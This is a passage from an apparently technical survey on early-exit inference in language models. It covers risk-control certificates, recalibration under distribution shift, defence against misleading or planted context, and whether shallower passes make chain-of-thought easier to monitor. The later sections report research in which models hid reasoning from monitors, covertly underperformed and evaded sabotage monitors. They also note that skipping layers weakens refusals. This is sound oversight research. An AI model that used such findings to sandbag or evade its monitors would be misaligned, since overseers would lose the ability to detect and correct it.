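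The delay depends on the size of the violation. If every loss is 0 or 1 and the risk jumps to r, the logarithm of the stake grows per audited input by at most

r·ln(r/α) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − r)/(1 − α))

on average. Dividing ln(20) by this rate gives the shortest possible average delay for a gambler who starts at the moment of the jump. For α = 5%:

| New risk | Audited inputs before the alarm | Requests, if the operator audits 1% |
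|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 7% | 800 | 80,000 |
| 10% | 145 | 14,500 |
| 25% | 13 | 1,300 |

Real delays are longer, because the gambler has to learn the right bet size and the operator may have to wait for labels. Timans and colleagues also find that violations late in a stream take longer to detect, since earlier good results count against an alarm. Basing the bets only on recent inputs speeds up detection but makes the bets noisier.

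In one experiment, Timans and colleagues monitored a classifier of satellite images over the five years after its training data ended. Comparing the running average loss with the limit raised some alarms too early. Among the methods that control false alarms, the betting test had the shortest delays.

The risk may be above α even if no alarm has been raised. As the table shows, a small violation can go undetected for hundreds of thousands of requests.

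A sudden rise in the share of requests that exit early is a warning sign that is easier to monitor, since detecting it requires no full-model runs or labels. The rise may just mean that the questions have become easier, so the operator should respond with more audits.

### Updating the threshold during use

Audited inputs can also serve as new calibration data. But an ordinary certificate holds only for one sample size fixed in advance, so it is not enough if the operator recalculates the threshold after every input. Hultberg and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the usual margins let the risk exceed α infinitely often as the calibration set grows.

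Their own margin keeps the risk below α at every sample size at once, with probability 1 − δ. It shrinks in proportion to √(ln(ln n)/n) as the sample size n grows, and they prove that no margin fixed in advance can shrink at a faster rate and still give this guarantee. For α = δ = 5%, the method needs at least 138 inputs without a loss before it can issue its first certificate. With 1,000 inputs it permits 25 losses, compared with 38 for the exact binomial test at a single sample size. An operator who plans to use this margin from the start can add inputs after a failed attempt and test again. The method requires losses that never rise with the threshold, so early exit needs the earlier fix, which replaces the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any higher one.

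Anytime-valid updating solves the problem of repeated testing but assumes all inputs come from the same distribution. After a shift, old inputs still dominate the average. Hultberg and colleagues also give a version for shifted inputs, but it requires the exact weights.

An adaptive threshold responds to recent losses directly. Timans and colleagues discuss a rule by Feldman and colleagues, called rolling risk control, which for early exit changes the threshold after each audited input to

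λ + η(L − α),

where η is a small step size. With η = 0.01 and α = 5%, a loss raises the threshold by 0.0095, and an input without a loss lowers it by 0.0005. The changes balance when one audited input in 20 is a loss.

Adding up the changes gives a limit on the average loss. Above a threshold of 1, no input exits early and the losses stop, so the threshold can never exceed 1.0095. If it starts at 0.9, the average loss over 1,000 audited inputs is at most

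5% + (1.0095 − 0.9) / (0.01 × 1,000) ≈ 6.1%.

This holds for any sequence of inputs, including one chosen by an attacker. Starting from a threshold of 0.5, 53 losses in a row send everything to the full model. If the operator audits 1% of traffic, observing those losses takes about 5,300 requests. The operator has to choose the audited requests unpredictably, or an attacker could send harmful inputs only when no audit is due.

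The limit applies to the average over time, so the threshold in use on any particular day has no guarantee. A long quiet period can lower the threshold too far, and many losses may follow before it recovers.

Bajpai and Hanawal's method adapts the threshold without labels or full-model runs, partly because fixed thresholds fail under shift. But they train its reliability network on labeled data before deployment, so a shift can make the network's estimates wrong too, and a violation could then last indefinitely.

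### Recalibrating

Recalibration gives the operator a new certificate without requiring a theory of what changed. At α = δ = 5%, it takes at least 59 new inputs, or 72 when choosing between two families of rules. With only 25 or 50, the procedure of Dong and colleagues certified nothing and returned to full reasoning. They tried larger samples on the 37 pairs that had enough data:

| New calibration questions | Tokens saved, fixed budget | Tokens saved, learned rule with its old classifier |
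|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| 200 | 19.1% | 17.9% |
| Half of the new benchmark | 23.8% | 21.3% |

Once the operator has certified a new threshold, an outdated classifier affects only the savings, so the operator can decide separately whether to retrain the learned rule. Over the 32 pairs with a Qwen3 model, retraining raised the rule's savings from 23.1% to 28.2%, compared with 21.1% for the fixed budget. Over the 12 pairs with an R1 model, retraining raised the savings from 8.2% to 14.3%, still below the fixed budget's 19.4%.

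After an alarm, the operator can send all traffic to the full model. This stops the losses and helps build the new calibration set, because each full run of a classifier or a reasoning model can show what every exit would have returned. If the loss is disagreement with the full model, a busy service may collect enough inputs within minutes. Spreading the sample over a longer period is safer, since a few minutes of traffic may not resemble the coming month.

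Recalibrating on a schedule limits how long a violation can last to the time between recalibrations, plus any wait for labels. Each new certificate has its own failure probability. With δ = 5% and weekly recalibration, the threshold's risk could exceed α in an average of up to 2.6 weeks a year, even if the traffic never changes within a week.

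## Early exit as protection against misleading context

The certificates described so far are meant to preserve the full model's answer, which is the wrong goal when the prompt contains false information and the full model follows it. Many prompts include worked examples for the model to imitate or passages from retrieved documents, some of which may be mistaken or planted by an attacker. Wynn and colleagues therefore compare the truncated model with a different reference, the same model's answer without the examples or passages. They mainly aim to limit the harm from bad context, and saving computation is a side benefit.

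Recent models still follow false examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, showed models several examples that all obeyed one pseudoscientific rule, then asked a question to which the rule gave a wrong answer. The prompts hinted that the rule was, for instance, only someone's personal theory. Among responses that matched either the true answer or the rule's answer, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true one 55% of the time, and five other recent models did so 14% to 45% of the time. Among the Qwen3 base models, the one with 14 billion parameters was much better at learning from valid examples than the one with 0.6 billion, but its share of true answers was lower, at 24.1% compared with 27.6%.

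### Overthinking

Early exit might help because false examples reduce accuracy largely in the later layers. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models up to 40 labeled examples of a text classification task. In some prompts every label was wrong in a consistent way, for example with positive reviews marked negative and negative ones marked positive. They read off the model's prediction after each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with wrong labels as with right ones. After a certain depth, it rose with right labels and fell with wrong ones. They call this decline *overthinking*.

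The table shows average accuracy over 14 tasks when they ran the full model and when they removed the late layers.

| Model | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, late layers removed | Right labels, full model | Right labels, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

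Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J shows a clear gain, and even there the removal recovers only 10 of the 28 points lost to wrong labels. Llama 2 7B also shows overthinking, since it was more accurate at layer 19 than at its last layer (32) on all 14 tasks.

The cause seems to be a few attention heads in the late layers that attend to earlier examples similar to the new input and copy their labels. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J closed an average of 39% of the accuracy gap between prompts with right labels and prompts with wrong ones.

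The right answers in the middle layers come from what the model learned about the task in training. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" on movie reviews, stopping early did no better than chance. Early exit therefore can't help when the model has to learn the task from the examples.

### Exiting early or discarding the context

Wynn and colleagues' system runs the model on the question and its context and exits as usual at the first permitted layer whose confidence score reaches λ. The score is the probability of the most likely answer. If the score doesn't reach λ even at the last layer, the system discards the context and returns the full model's answer to the question alone.

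This last step replaces the usual fallback to the full model with the context, because the context may mislead the full model too. It takes more computation than an ordinary full run, because the model runs once with the context and again without it.

The loss is the system's error minus the model's error without context. In the table, the full model always follows the context. Without context, the model would be right in the misleading cases and wrong in the helpful ones.

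| Context | System's behavior | Disagreement with full model | Loss against the answer without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | ignores it and is right | 1 | 0 |
| Misleading | follows it and is wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Helpful | uses it and is right | 0 | −1 |
| Helpful | ignores it and is wrong | 1 | 0 |

A certificate based on disagreement would penalize the system for resisting false examples. The operator instead rescales the new loss and uses Learn then Test to certify λ, because the risk can both rise and fall as λ changes. A safe setting always exists because a threshold that no score can reach sends every question to the reference and gives a loss of zero.

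### The experiments

Wynn and colleagues tested eight classification tasks, covering sentiment, hate speech and topics, on four models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, and a version of each with extra training to improve its intermediate predictions. Half of the prompts contained correct examples and half contained examples with permuted labels. The models often did as well without examples as with correct ones, apparently because they had memorized some of the datasets. The researchers therefore replaced the labels with words such as "river" and "stone" and explained in the prompt which word stood for which label.

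Calibration used half of each dataset, and testing used the other half. The average risk stayed under the limit for every task, model and tolerance. It also stayed under the limit when wrong examples appeared in 5%, 10%, 25% or 90% of prompts, provided the calibration set had the same mixture. At α = 5%, rescaling the loss let the system run 53% fewer layers on average than clipping improvements to zero did.

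The experiment on longer answers used T5-Large and SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions in which some passages don't contain the answer. Those passages served as the misleading context. The dataset has no correct answers for such questions, so GPT-5 wrote up to five for each. The system discarded the passage on 3.0% of the misleading questions and 0.9% of the answerable ones. When it discarded the passage on a misleading question, the answer without the passage beat the early-exit answer 71% of the time.

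### How much protection this shows

A valid certificate keeps the average risk under the limit by design, so the classification results mostly confirm that the method works as intended. They say little about misleading prompts on their own. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time without examples, 80% with correct examples and 40% with wrong ones. If half of the prompts contain wrong examples, a system that always follows its context has an average loss of

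0.5 × 20% − 0.5 × 20% = 0.

It meets a 5% limit without any protection. If only a tenth of the prompts contain wrong examples, the average loss is −16%, so the limit is even easier to meet.

Clipping stops gains on good context from offsetting harm on bad context. When half the prompts are misleading and α = 5%, it limits the risk on those prompts to 10%. Wynn and colleagues find that clipping is more conservative on misleading prompts, but that the risk on them can still exceed α. Rescaling therefore saves computation partly by limiting harm less strictly.

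On SQuAD, at a threshold of 0.5, the answer without the passage was better than the early-exit answer on about 20% of the misleading questions. The model used the fallback on 3.0% of the misleading questions, and it improved the answer in 71% of those cases, or about 2% of all misleading questions. If the two figures come from similar thresholds, the fallback improved roughly a tenth of the answers it could have improved. Low confidence is evidence of bad context, since the fallback was three times as common on misleading questions, but the model is usually confident enough to exit even when the context is bad. The passages tested were merely unhelpful, and a passage with a planted false answer might make the model more confident and the fallback rarer.

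The rule for generated text gets weaker as answers get longer, because the system keeps the passage if even one token in the answer reaches the threshold. If each token independently had an even chance of falling short, the system would discard the passage for 3% of five-token answers and about one in a million 20-token answers. Wynn and colleagues tried two stricter rules. Requiring every token to reach the threshold led the system to discard the passage for every question, and requiring an average confidence of at least 0.3 led it to do so for 99%.

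The paper lists several limits. The guarantee covers only the average, so it allows rare but severe violations. Long outputs are still a challenge, and the calibration data must match the prompts in use. In the example above, increasing the share of wrong examples from 50% to 80% would raise the risk from zero to 12%.

The system can't know in advance whether a context is misleading, so it has to use the same threshold for every prompt. But the operator knows which calibration prompts have misleading contexts, and can require the threshold to pass a separate test on those prompts, with improvements counted as zero so that they can't offset harm. The certificate would then limit the harm from misleading contexts like those in the calibration set, though the only threshold that passes might be one that rarely uses any context.

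It still wouldn't cover an attacker who invents a new kind of misleading context. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a guarantee for that case. Its system divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. A planted passage can affect only its own group's answer. For some questions, Xiang, Wu and colleagues can therefore prove a minimum answer quality against any attacker who adds no more than a fixed number of passages, even one who knows the defense.

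### When the late layers are right

Exiting early helps only if the model reaches the right answer before the misleading context overrides it. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) placed a user's mistaken opinion before multiple-choice questions, and seven models agreed with it 64% of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's answer became dominant around layer 19, but the model had not formed a strong preference for the right answer at any earlier layer. An early exit would therefore not have returned a better answer, whereas removing the opinion could help.

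In other cases the late layers improve the answer. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, gave models an image with a false description, such as a picture of a red car with text calling it blue. In one model, the prediction moved toward the text in the later layers for 85% of wrong answers, and toward the image for 89% of right answers. Always stopping early would lose some of these right answers.

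*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) describes questions on which the middle layers favor the wrong answer and the late layers correct it. Deng switched off the contribution of the last 15% of layers in a 7B model, on a task about who did what to whom. This changed 29% of answers in the third of questions where the middle layers favored the wrong answer most strongly, and 3% in the third where they favored it least.

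Skipping layers can also weaken refusals. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, tested two methods that skip layers in Llama 3 8B. On one set of harmful requests, the share of harmful responses rose from 8% for the full model to 42% with one method and 31% with the other. The intermediate vectors already contained signs that a request was harmful, but later layers still affected whether the model refused. Restoring a skipped layer reduced or increased unsafe responses, depending on which layers ran.

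### What the reference makes "safe" mean

If risk is measured against the model's answer without context, a system that ignores its context entirely has zero risk. Yet people supply context because it usually helps. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that changing an answer in response to context is a fault only when the model gives an unsupported claim more weight than it deserves.

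Wynn and colleagues looked for thresholds that keep at least 95% of the accuracy gained from correct examples and still beat the full model on wrong ones. They found such thresholds on most of their tasks. But beating the full model on wrong examples is a lower standard than matching the model's accuracy without examples, and on some tasks they found a direct tradeoff between resisting wrong examples and benefiting from correct ones. An operator who cares about both can set one limit on harm from misleading context and another on right answers lost when the context is good, but there may be no threshold that meets both limits.

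Wynn and colleagues use the model's behavior without user-supplied examples as their reference because, they argue, developers test it extensively, which makes it more predictable. This is reasonable for classifying reviews, but less so when the answer depends on information in the context. If a patient's record mentions a penicillin allergy, a recommendation made without the record could be dangerous. *C-RAG* (2024) reports lower certified risks for models with retrieved documents than for the same models without them. The operator also has to decide what counts as context. Wynn and colleagues remove the examples but keep the task instructions. A system that discarded its safety instructions along with a suspicious document would have a worse reference.

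The guarantee is relative:

error of the system = error of the reference + risk.

If the reference gives harmful answers to 10% of requests, a 5% tolerance permits harmful answers to 15%, and a system that reproduces all of the reference's failures has a risk of zero. The same holds for other references. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) measures harm against what a human expert would have answered alone, so mistakes the expert would have made anyway don't count.

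*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the failures themselves. The method starts from a system assumed to be safe, meaning that it already meets the limit, and uses calibration data from running that system to set how far a new version may depart from it. A cap restricts how much more likely the new version may make any action than the old one does, so a low cap keeps the two versions close.

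An operator who isn't sure about the reference can certify it first. Suppose one test shows that the reference fails on at most 2% of inputs, and another shows that the system adds failures on at most 3%, each with 97.5% confidence. The system then fails on at most 5% of inputs, with 95% confidence. If the reference doesn't pass its test, falling back to it is not a safe default, and the system would have to decline to answer or pass the question to a person.

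## Judging an architecture change meant to keep reasoning readable

Early exit has another proposed use in safety. Overseers can read a model's chain of thought, but not most of what goes on inside its layers. If a model ran fewer layers for each token, it might have to write down reasoning that it would otherwise do unseen. In *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning*, Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026) therefore train models to exit at shallow layers.

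A certificate can show that a model with this kind of architecture change still performs its task, but not that its reasoning has become easier to oversee. Pavlova and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Why fewer layers might mean more writing

In a transformer, information can get from the last layer back to the first only through a token the model writes, so a long computation in which each step depends on the one before has to pass through the text. But the model runs through its layers for every token, even those that are easy to predict. Training encourages it to use the spare layers for anything that helps with later tokens, and Pavlova and colleagues cite evidence that models prepare for words several positions ahead. Some models have learned to solve problems while writing only filler.

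Removing the spare layers on easy tokens would leave less room for this, though hard tokens could still use every layer. Penalizing suspicious statements in a chain of thought also carries a known risk of teaching the model to hide them without changing what it does. The method avoids this risk because the exit reward depends on how many layers the model runs, which puts no direct pressure on the content of the text.

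According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind also found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning was still legible. A post-training step that made reasoning easier to monitor would be valuable now, especially if it also saved computation.

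### Exit heads and two stages of training

Pavlova and colleagues add an exit head after every fifth layer, a small readout that turns the layer's vector into a probability of stopping there. The model then stops at random with that probability. If it stops, the vector goes unchanged to the output map. When later tokens attend to this token at the skipped layers, they use keys and values computed from the same vector, as in CALM. Training adjusts the exit heads and LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights.

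The first stage is self-distillation, in which the original model acts as a teacher for its modified copy. For each token, Pavlova and colleagues compare the prediction at layer k with the final layer's and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence Dₖ, which is zero when the two are identical. They convert it into a chance of stopping at layer k, given that the model has got that far:

sₖ = 2(1 − σ(c·Dₖ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

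The constant c, which they call the KL factor, sets how closely the predictions must match. The overall probability of exiting at layer k is

p(exit at k) = sₖ · Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ₖ₎ (1 − sⱼ),

and the final layer takes whatever probability remains.

Suppose a model has three possible exits with divergences of 3, 1 and 0.1, and c = 1. The values of sₖ are 0.09, 0.54 and 0.95, so the model should leave at the first exit 9% of the time, at the second 49%, at the third 40%, and run every layer 2% of the time. This standard is fairly loose, because a divergence of 1 can mean that the final layer assigns 100% probability to a token that the middle layer assigns only 37%. With c = 4, the chance of stopping at such a layer once the model reaches it falls from 54% to 4%.

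The copy learns to match both the teacher's final predictions and exit layers sampled from these probabilities. In the second stage, reinforcement learning pushes it to exit earlier than it needs to for matching the teacher. The reward is

R = R_task − λ·(average exit layer) − β·D_KL(trained model ‖ base model).

R_task rewards correct answers, λ sets the penalty for each layer used, and the last term penalizes drifting too far from the model's original predictions. The reward doesn't penalize length, so a model that loses accuracy by exiting early may recover it by writing more.

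### What the experiments measured

Pavlova and colleagues tried five values of the KL factor on a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 50 school arithmetic problems. GPT-5 graded the output's coherence from 1 to 10. The last column can be derived from the two before it.

| KL factor | Coherence | Tokens that exited early | Layer computation saved | Layers skipped per early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
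| 0.25 | 1.1 | 59% | 22.4% | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 49% | 8.1% | 4.6 |
| 1.0 (standard setting) | 7.5 | 47% | 6.4% | 3.8 |
| 2.0 | 8.4 | 43% | 5.3% | 3.5 |
| 4.0 | 8.5 | 37% | 4.6% | 3.5 |
| Unmodified model | 8.9 | 0% | 0% | none |

At the standard setting, nearly half of the tokens exited early, but they skipped fewer than four layers each. The only setting that removed a large share of the computation made the output incoherent. These results come from self-distillation alone, before any reward for stopping early.

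In the second stage, they trained Qwen3-4B on questions about what characters in a story know and believe. On 60 prompts, accuracy rose from 47% after self-distillation to between 55% and 60%, which was above the unmodified model's accuracy. Average layer use fell from 98% to about 95%, and to 90% in some of the five runs. Coherence stayed slightly below the unmodified model's.

The gain in accuracy is encouraging, but the reward also favored correct answers, so ordinary training on the task could explain the gain. A comparison model with the same training and λ = 0 would separate the two effects. Pavlova and colleagues observe that the model mostly learned to skip the last layer and used even fewer layers for a few easy tokens, such as "-talk" in "walkie-talkie". Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so always skipping the last one would by itself reduce layer use to 97%. A comparison with the original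 model without its last layer would therefore also be useful.

The change is meant to make the model write more, but the paper gives no figures for how much more it wrote. Even an increase wouldn't show that the change worked, because the reward depends on the average exit layer. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens at full depth and then learns to add 100 predictable ones at half depth. Its average depth falls to 75%, but its total computation rises by half.

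### The missing certificate

Pavlova and colleagues give no risk-control certificate, so an operator deploying such a model would have to design one. The textual distance that CALM used is the wrong loss here because it would penalize the additional written reasoning that the change is meant to produce. The loss should compare outcomes and ignore differences in reasoning, as lost-correct does.

With 60 fresh prompts and α = δ = 5%, a modified model passes the exact binomial test only if it has no losses, because the p-value is 4.6% with no losses and 19% with one. A model with a true risk of 1% would pass about 55% of the time. The prompts must be fresh because the developer may have used the earlier ones to choose a checkpoint or a value of λ.

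Random sampling makes this test harder to pass, because each model writes its own reasoning. An exact copy of a model that is right 90% of the time on every question has a lost-correct risk of 9%, as in the earlier example, so it would almost never get through 60 prompts without a loss. Running each model five times per prompt and comparing the majority results reduces that risk to 0.85%, and the copy would then pass about 60% of the time. The certificate would cover only majority results, which suits an operator checking whether the model has lost an ability, but not one who needs a limit on the risk for individual answers.

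As with shortened chains of thought, the written reasoning needs a separate loss. The operator could measure its legibility on a scale Davies and Bearman recommend for disclosures, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A loss would occur when the original's reasoning scores at least 3 and the modified model's scores less. Refusals also need their own loss, since skipping late layers has weakened them in other models.

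An operator can also tune the exit heads after training by adding a constant to their outputs, which makes exits more or less likely. Pavlova and colleagues don't use this option, but one could certify a value for the constant with Learn then Test. Turning exits off completely doesn't restore the original model, because the adapters have changed its weights, so the fallback has to be the original itself. The original works badly as a fallback for single inputs, because a system that sent it the hardest questions would allow the most hidden computation on the questions that need the most reasoning.

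Every retraining produces a different model, which needs a new certificate. A developer who trains five versions and plans to deploy whichever passes has to divide δ among them, and each version then needs at least 90 prompts without a loss.

### Four claims

Someone who proposes this change as a safety measure is making several claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What Pavlova and colleagues report |
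|---|---|---|
| The modified model does its tasks as well as the original | Outcome losses on fresh prompts and an exact test | Accuracy on 60 prompts, without a certificate |
| This also holds in deployment | Prompts from real traffic, and checks for shift | Results on the kinds of task used in training |
| The model does less hidden computation | Longest unseen computation, total layers run per answer, and ability without written reasoning | Average share of layers per token |
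| Overseers detect more misbehavior | Monitoring tests on both models, with and without access to the reasoning | None |

A certificate supports only the claim about tasks. Extending it to deployment requires the remedies for distribution shift described earlier. A change in traffic could affect both accuracy and how often the model exits. On unfamiliar inputs, the middle layers may predict the final answer less well, so the model would exit less often and do the most unseen computation on the inputs developers had tested least. The operator can watch for this in the logs, which record every exit.

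### Has hidden computation fallen?

A model's *opaque serial depth* is the length of its longest computation between two points that people can interpret, such as two written tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes it as a measure of how long a chain of reasoning the model can carry out unseen. The average number of layers per token is a poor measure of this.

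Researchers calculate a network's depth by breaking it down into simple operations with at most two inputs and counting the operations along the longest path. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because pairs can be added at the same time. A neuron that multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the products and applies an activation function therefore has a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Strictly, the measure is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody can find that circuit for a real model, so the published figures are upper bounds.

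Architectures differ on this measure mainly in how their depth grows. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of each vector.

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer that writes its reasoning | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a vector from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors instead of words | L × reasoning steps × (log T + log D) |
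| Model with a lasting memory made of vectors | no limit |

All of this depends on what counts as interpretable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that developers can apply before training. Roughly, a point in the computation counts as interpretable if the model produces ordinary tokens there, learned their meanings from human material, and has not been modified in a way that makes it treat them as another kind of data. The standard does not account for whether later training has made the text hard to read, so it measures how much room a model has for hidden reasoning, not how readable its written reasoning is.

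Sheffield's team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives a bound of 1,954 for Google's 26-layer Gemma 3 1B, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues give 4,490. The bounds differ because the two methods allow different operations in a single step and because one team looked harder for shortcuts than the other. A developer who reports a reduction therefore has to use the same method, with equal care, on the model before and after the change.

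The change that Pavlova and colleagues propose may not reduce opaque serial depth at all. Opaque serial depth is a maximum, and a model that can still run all its layers on a hard token has the same maximum as before. Redwood Research considers the greatest depth used in practice the most important figure and the spread of depths a useful addition. If a model learned never to use its last layer, the maximum would fall by only about 4% in a model like Gemma 3 1B. Redwood Research estimates that the depth of ordinary frontier models would grow by about 22% a year on past trends, which would cancel such a reduction in under three months.

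The main aim of Pavlova and colleagues, though, is to remove spare computation on easy tokens, where a model might prepare later steps. A measure of the longest path can miss this computation. The total number of layers run per answer is a closer measure of what they want. If layer use falls by 5% per token and the answer becomes 10% longer, the total rises by 4.5%. The change might still help if the extra tokens contain reasoning that the model used to do without writing it out.

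Comparing the modified model with the original, with and without written reasoning, is one way to test whether reasoning has moved into the text. If it has, the modified model should do worse than the original when both must answer immediately, and about as well when both can write first. Redwood Research warns that such tests are hard to standardize. A model may perform below its ability without some training for the test, and heavy training may give it new abilities.

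Another check is to compare what the text reveals with what the model's internal vectors reveal. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal vectors, and asked a second model to infer the answer from the text so far. On easy MMLU questions, the probes often identified the answer well before the text revealed it. On harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the probes and the second model improved at about the same pace. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once a probe was 95% confident saved 68% of its tokens on MMLU while keeping 97% of its accuracy, so most of that text came after the answer was predictable, and more text like it would tell an overseer little. If early exits move reasoning into the text, the probes' lead over the second model should shrink.

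### Do overseers detect more?

Davies and Bearman describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions. The model must need its written reasoning, the reasoning must be readable, it must reflect the model's actual computation, a monitor must catch harmful behavior, and the monitor must do better with the reasoning than with actions alone. The exit reward mainly affects the first condition.

A model's written reasoning can be uninformative even when the model needs it to answer correctly. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models patient records and asked for a thyroid diagnosis. They removed one detail at a time and sampled the reasoning a thousand or more times. If a model gives the right diagnosis in 50% of runs with a detail and 40% without it, at least (50 − 40) / 50, or 20%, of the right diagnoses with the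 detail depended on it. They then checked how often the reasoning used that detail.

In Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never included either as a factor. In these cases, the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the diagnosis without written reasoning, so it didn't already have the answer when it began writing. When Bürger and colleagues inserted the detail only at the point where the answer had settled, it had 7% of its full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence came through the written reasoning.

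The behavior was harmless and the largest model had 31 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for deliberate misconduct in frontier models. But the result shows how a model could do more of its reasoning in text, as Pavlova and colleagues intend, and still not reveal to a monitor what drove the answer. Similarly, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 11.8% of the cases where a misleading hint influenced the answer, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

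Bürger and colleagues suggest that monitoring may become reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive tokens mainly on what the monitor is looking for. This gives the early-exit proposal a more precise hypothesis to test. With shallower passes, the same reasoning should take more tokens, and some influences that now go unwritten might have to appear in the text.

A direct test would give the original and modified models the same scenarios, each with an opportunity for misconduct, and have the same monitor read both at the same false alarm rate. Scenarios where the monitor catches both models or neither can't show which is easier to oversee. If the monitor catches only one of the two models in 20 scenarios, it must catch the modified model in at least 15 of them to show at the 5% significance level that the modified model is easier to oversee.

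The test should include a monitor that is given only the model's actions. Suppose this monitor catches 40% of the original model's misconduct and 50% of the modified model's, while a monitor that also reads the reasoning catches 70% and 80%. Reading the reasoning adds 30 points for both models, so the modified model's reasoning is no more useful to the monitor than the original's. Detection improved by 10 points because the modified model's misconduct is easier to spot from its actions.

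The monitor also has to read the reasoning where the deployed model will write it. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compared a model's own thinking with reasoning in its visible answer. When Claude Sonnet 4 knew about the monitoring, it succeeded in covertly underperforming 47% of the time when it reasoned in the visible answer and 8% when it used its own thinking. Results from one setting are therefore poor evidence about the other.

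Reinforcement learning can make reasoning less informative. One cause, according to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), is rewards that fail to capture what the developer wants. The tests should therefore take place after all training has finished and include a model trained the same way but with λ = 0. Otherwise an improvement from the early exits could hide a loss from the rest of the training, or the loss could hide the improvement.

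Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose a less demanding first check in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A language model grades whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. A developer could run this check throughout training to catch problems early. Emmons and colleagues present it as a complement to tests in which a model tries to evade its monitor.

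### Faults that the copy keeps

Self-distillation trains the modified model to reproduce the original's predictions, including those that lead to misconduct. Lost-correct doesn't count faults that both models share, such as cheating that the grader accepts. It also doesn't count new misconduct on tasks the original got wrong. As with misleading context, an operator can choose a different reference or test the original for faults first.

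Serious misconduct is rare, so testing for it directly requires very large samples. Developers therefore instruct a model to sabotage a task or to underperform without the monitor detecting it. OpenAI's findings about evasion by Astra come largely from such tests. When instructed to, Astra could underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra, without such instructions, was better aligned than its predecessor.

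Staged tests show what a model can do when asked, but an operator can't use them to estimate how often it would misbehave unprompted. A model that misbehaved for its own reasons might choose other methods or write about them differently, and no calibration set drawn from staged cases covers that difference. Staged tests are most informative when the monitor fails, because one undetected attempt shows that evasion is possible.

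A developer who compares many scenarios and monitors after training may find one that favors the new model by chance. Redwood Research proposes that companies publish in advance what test results would convince them that a suspect architecture doesn't reduce monitorability, and how much performance they would give up to preserve monitorability. A developer could do the same for a change meant to improve monitorability, by committing to the scenarios, monitor, false-alarm rate and required gain before training the model.
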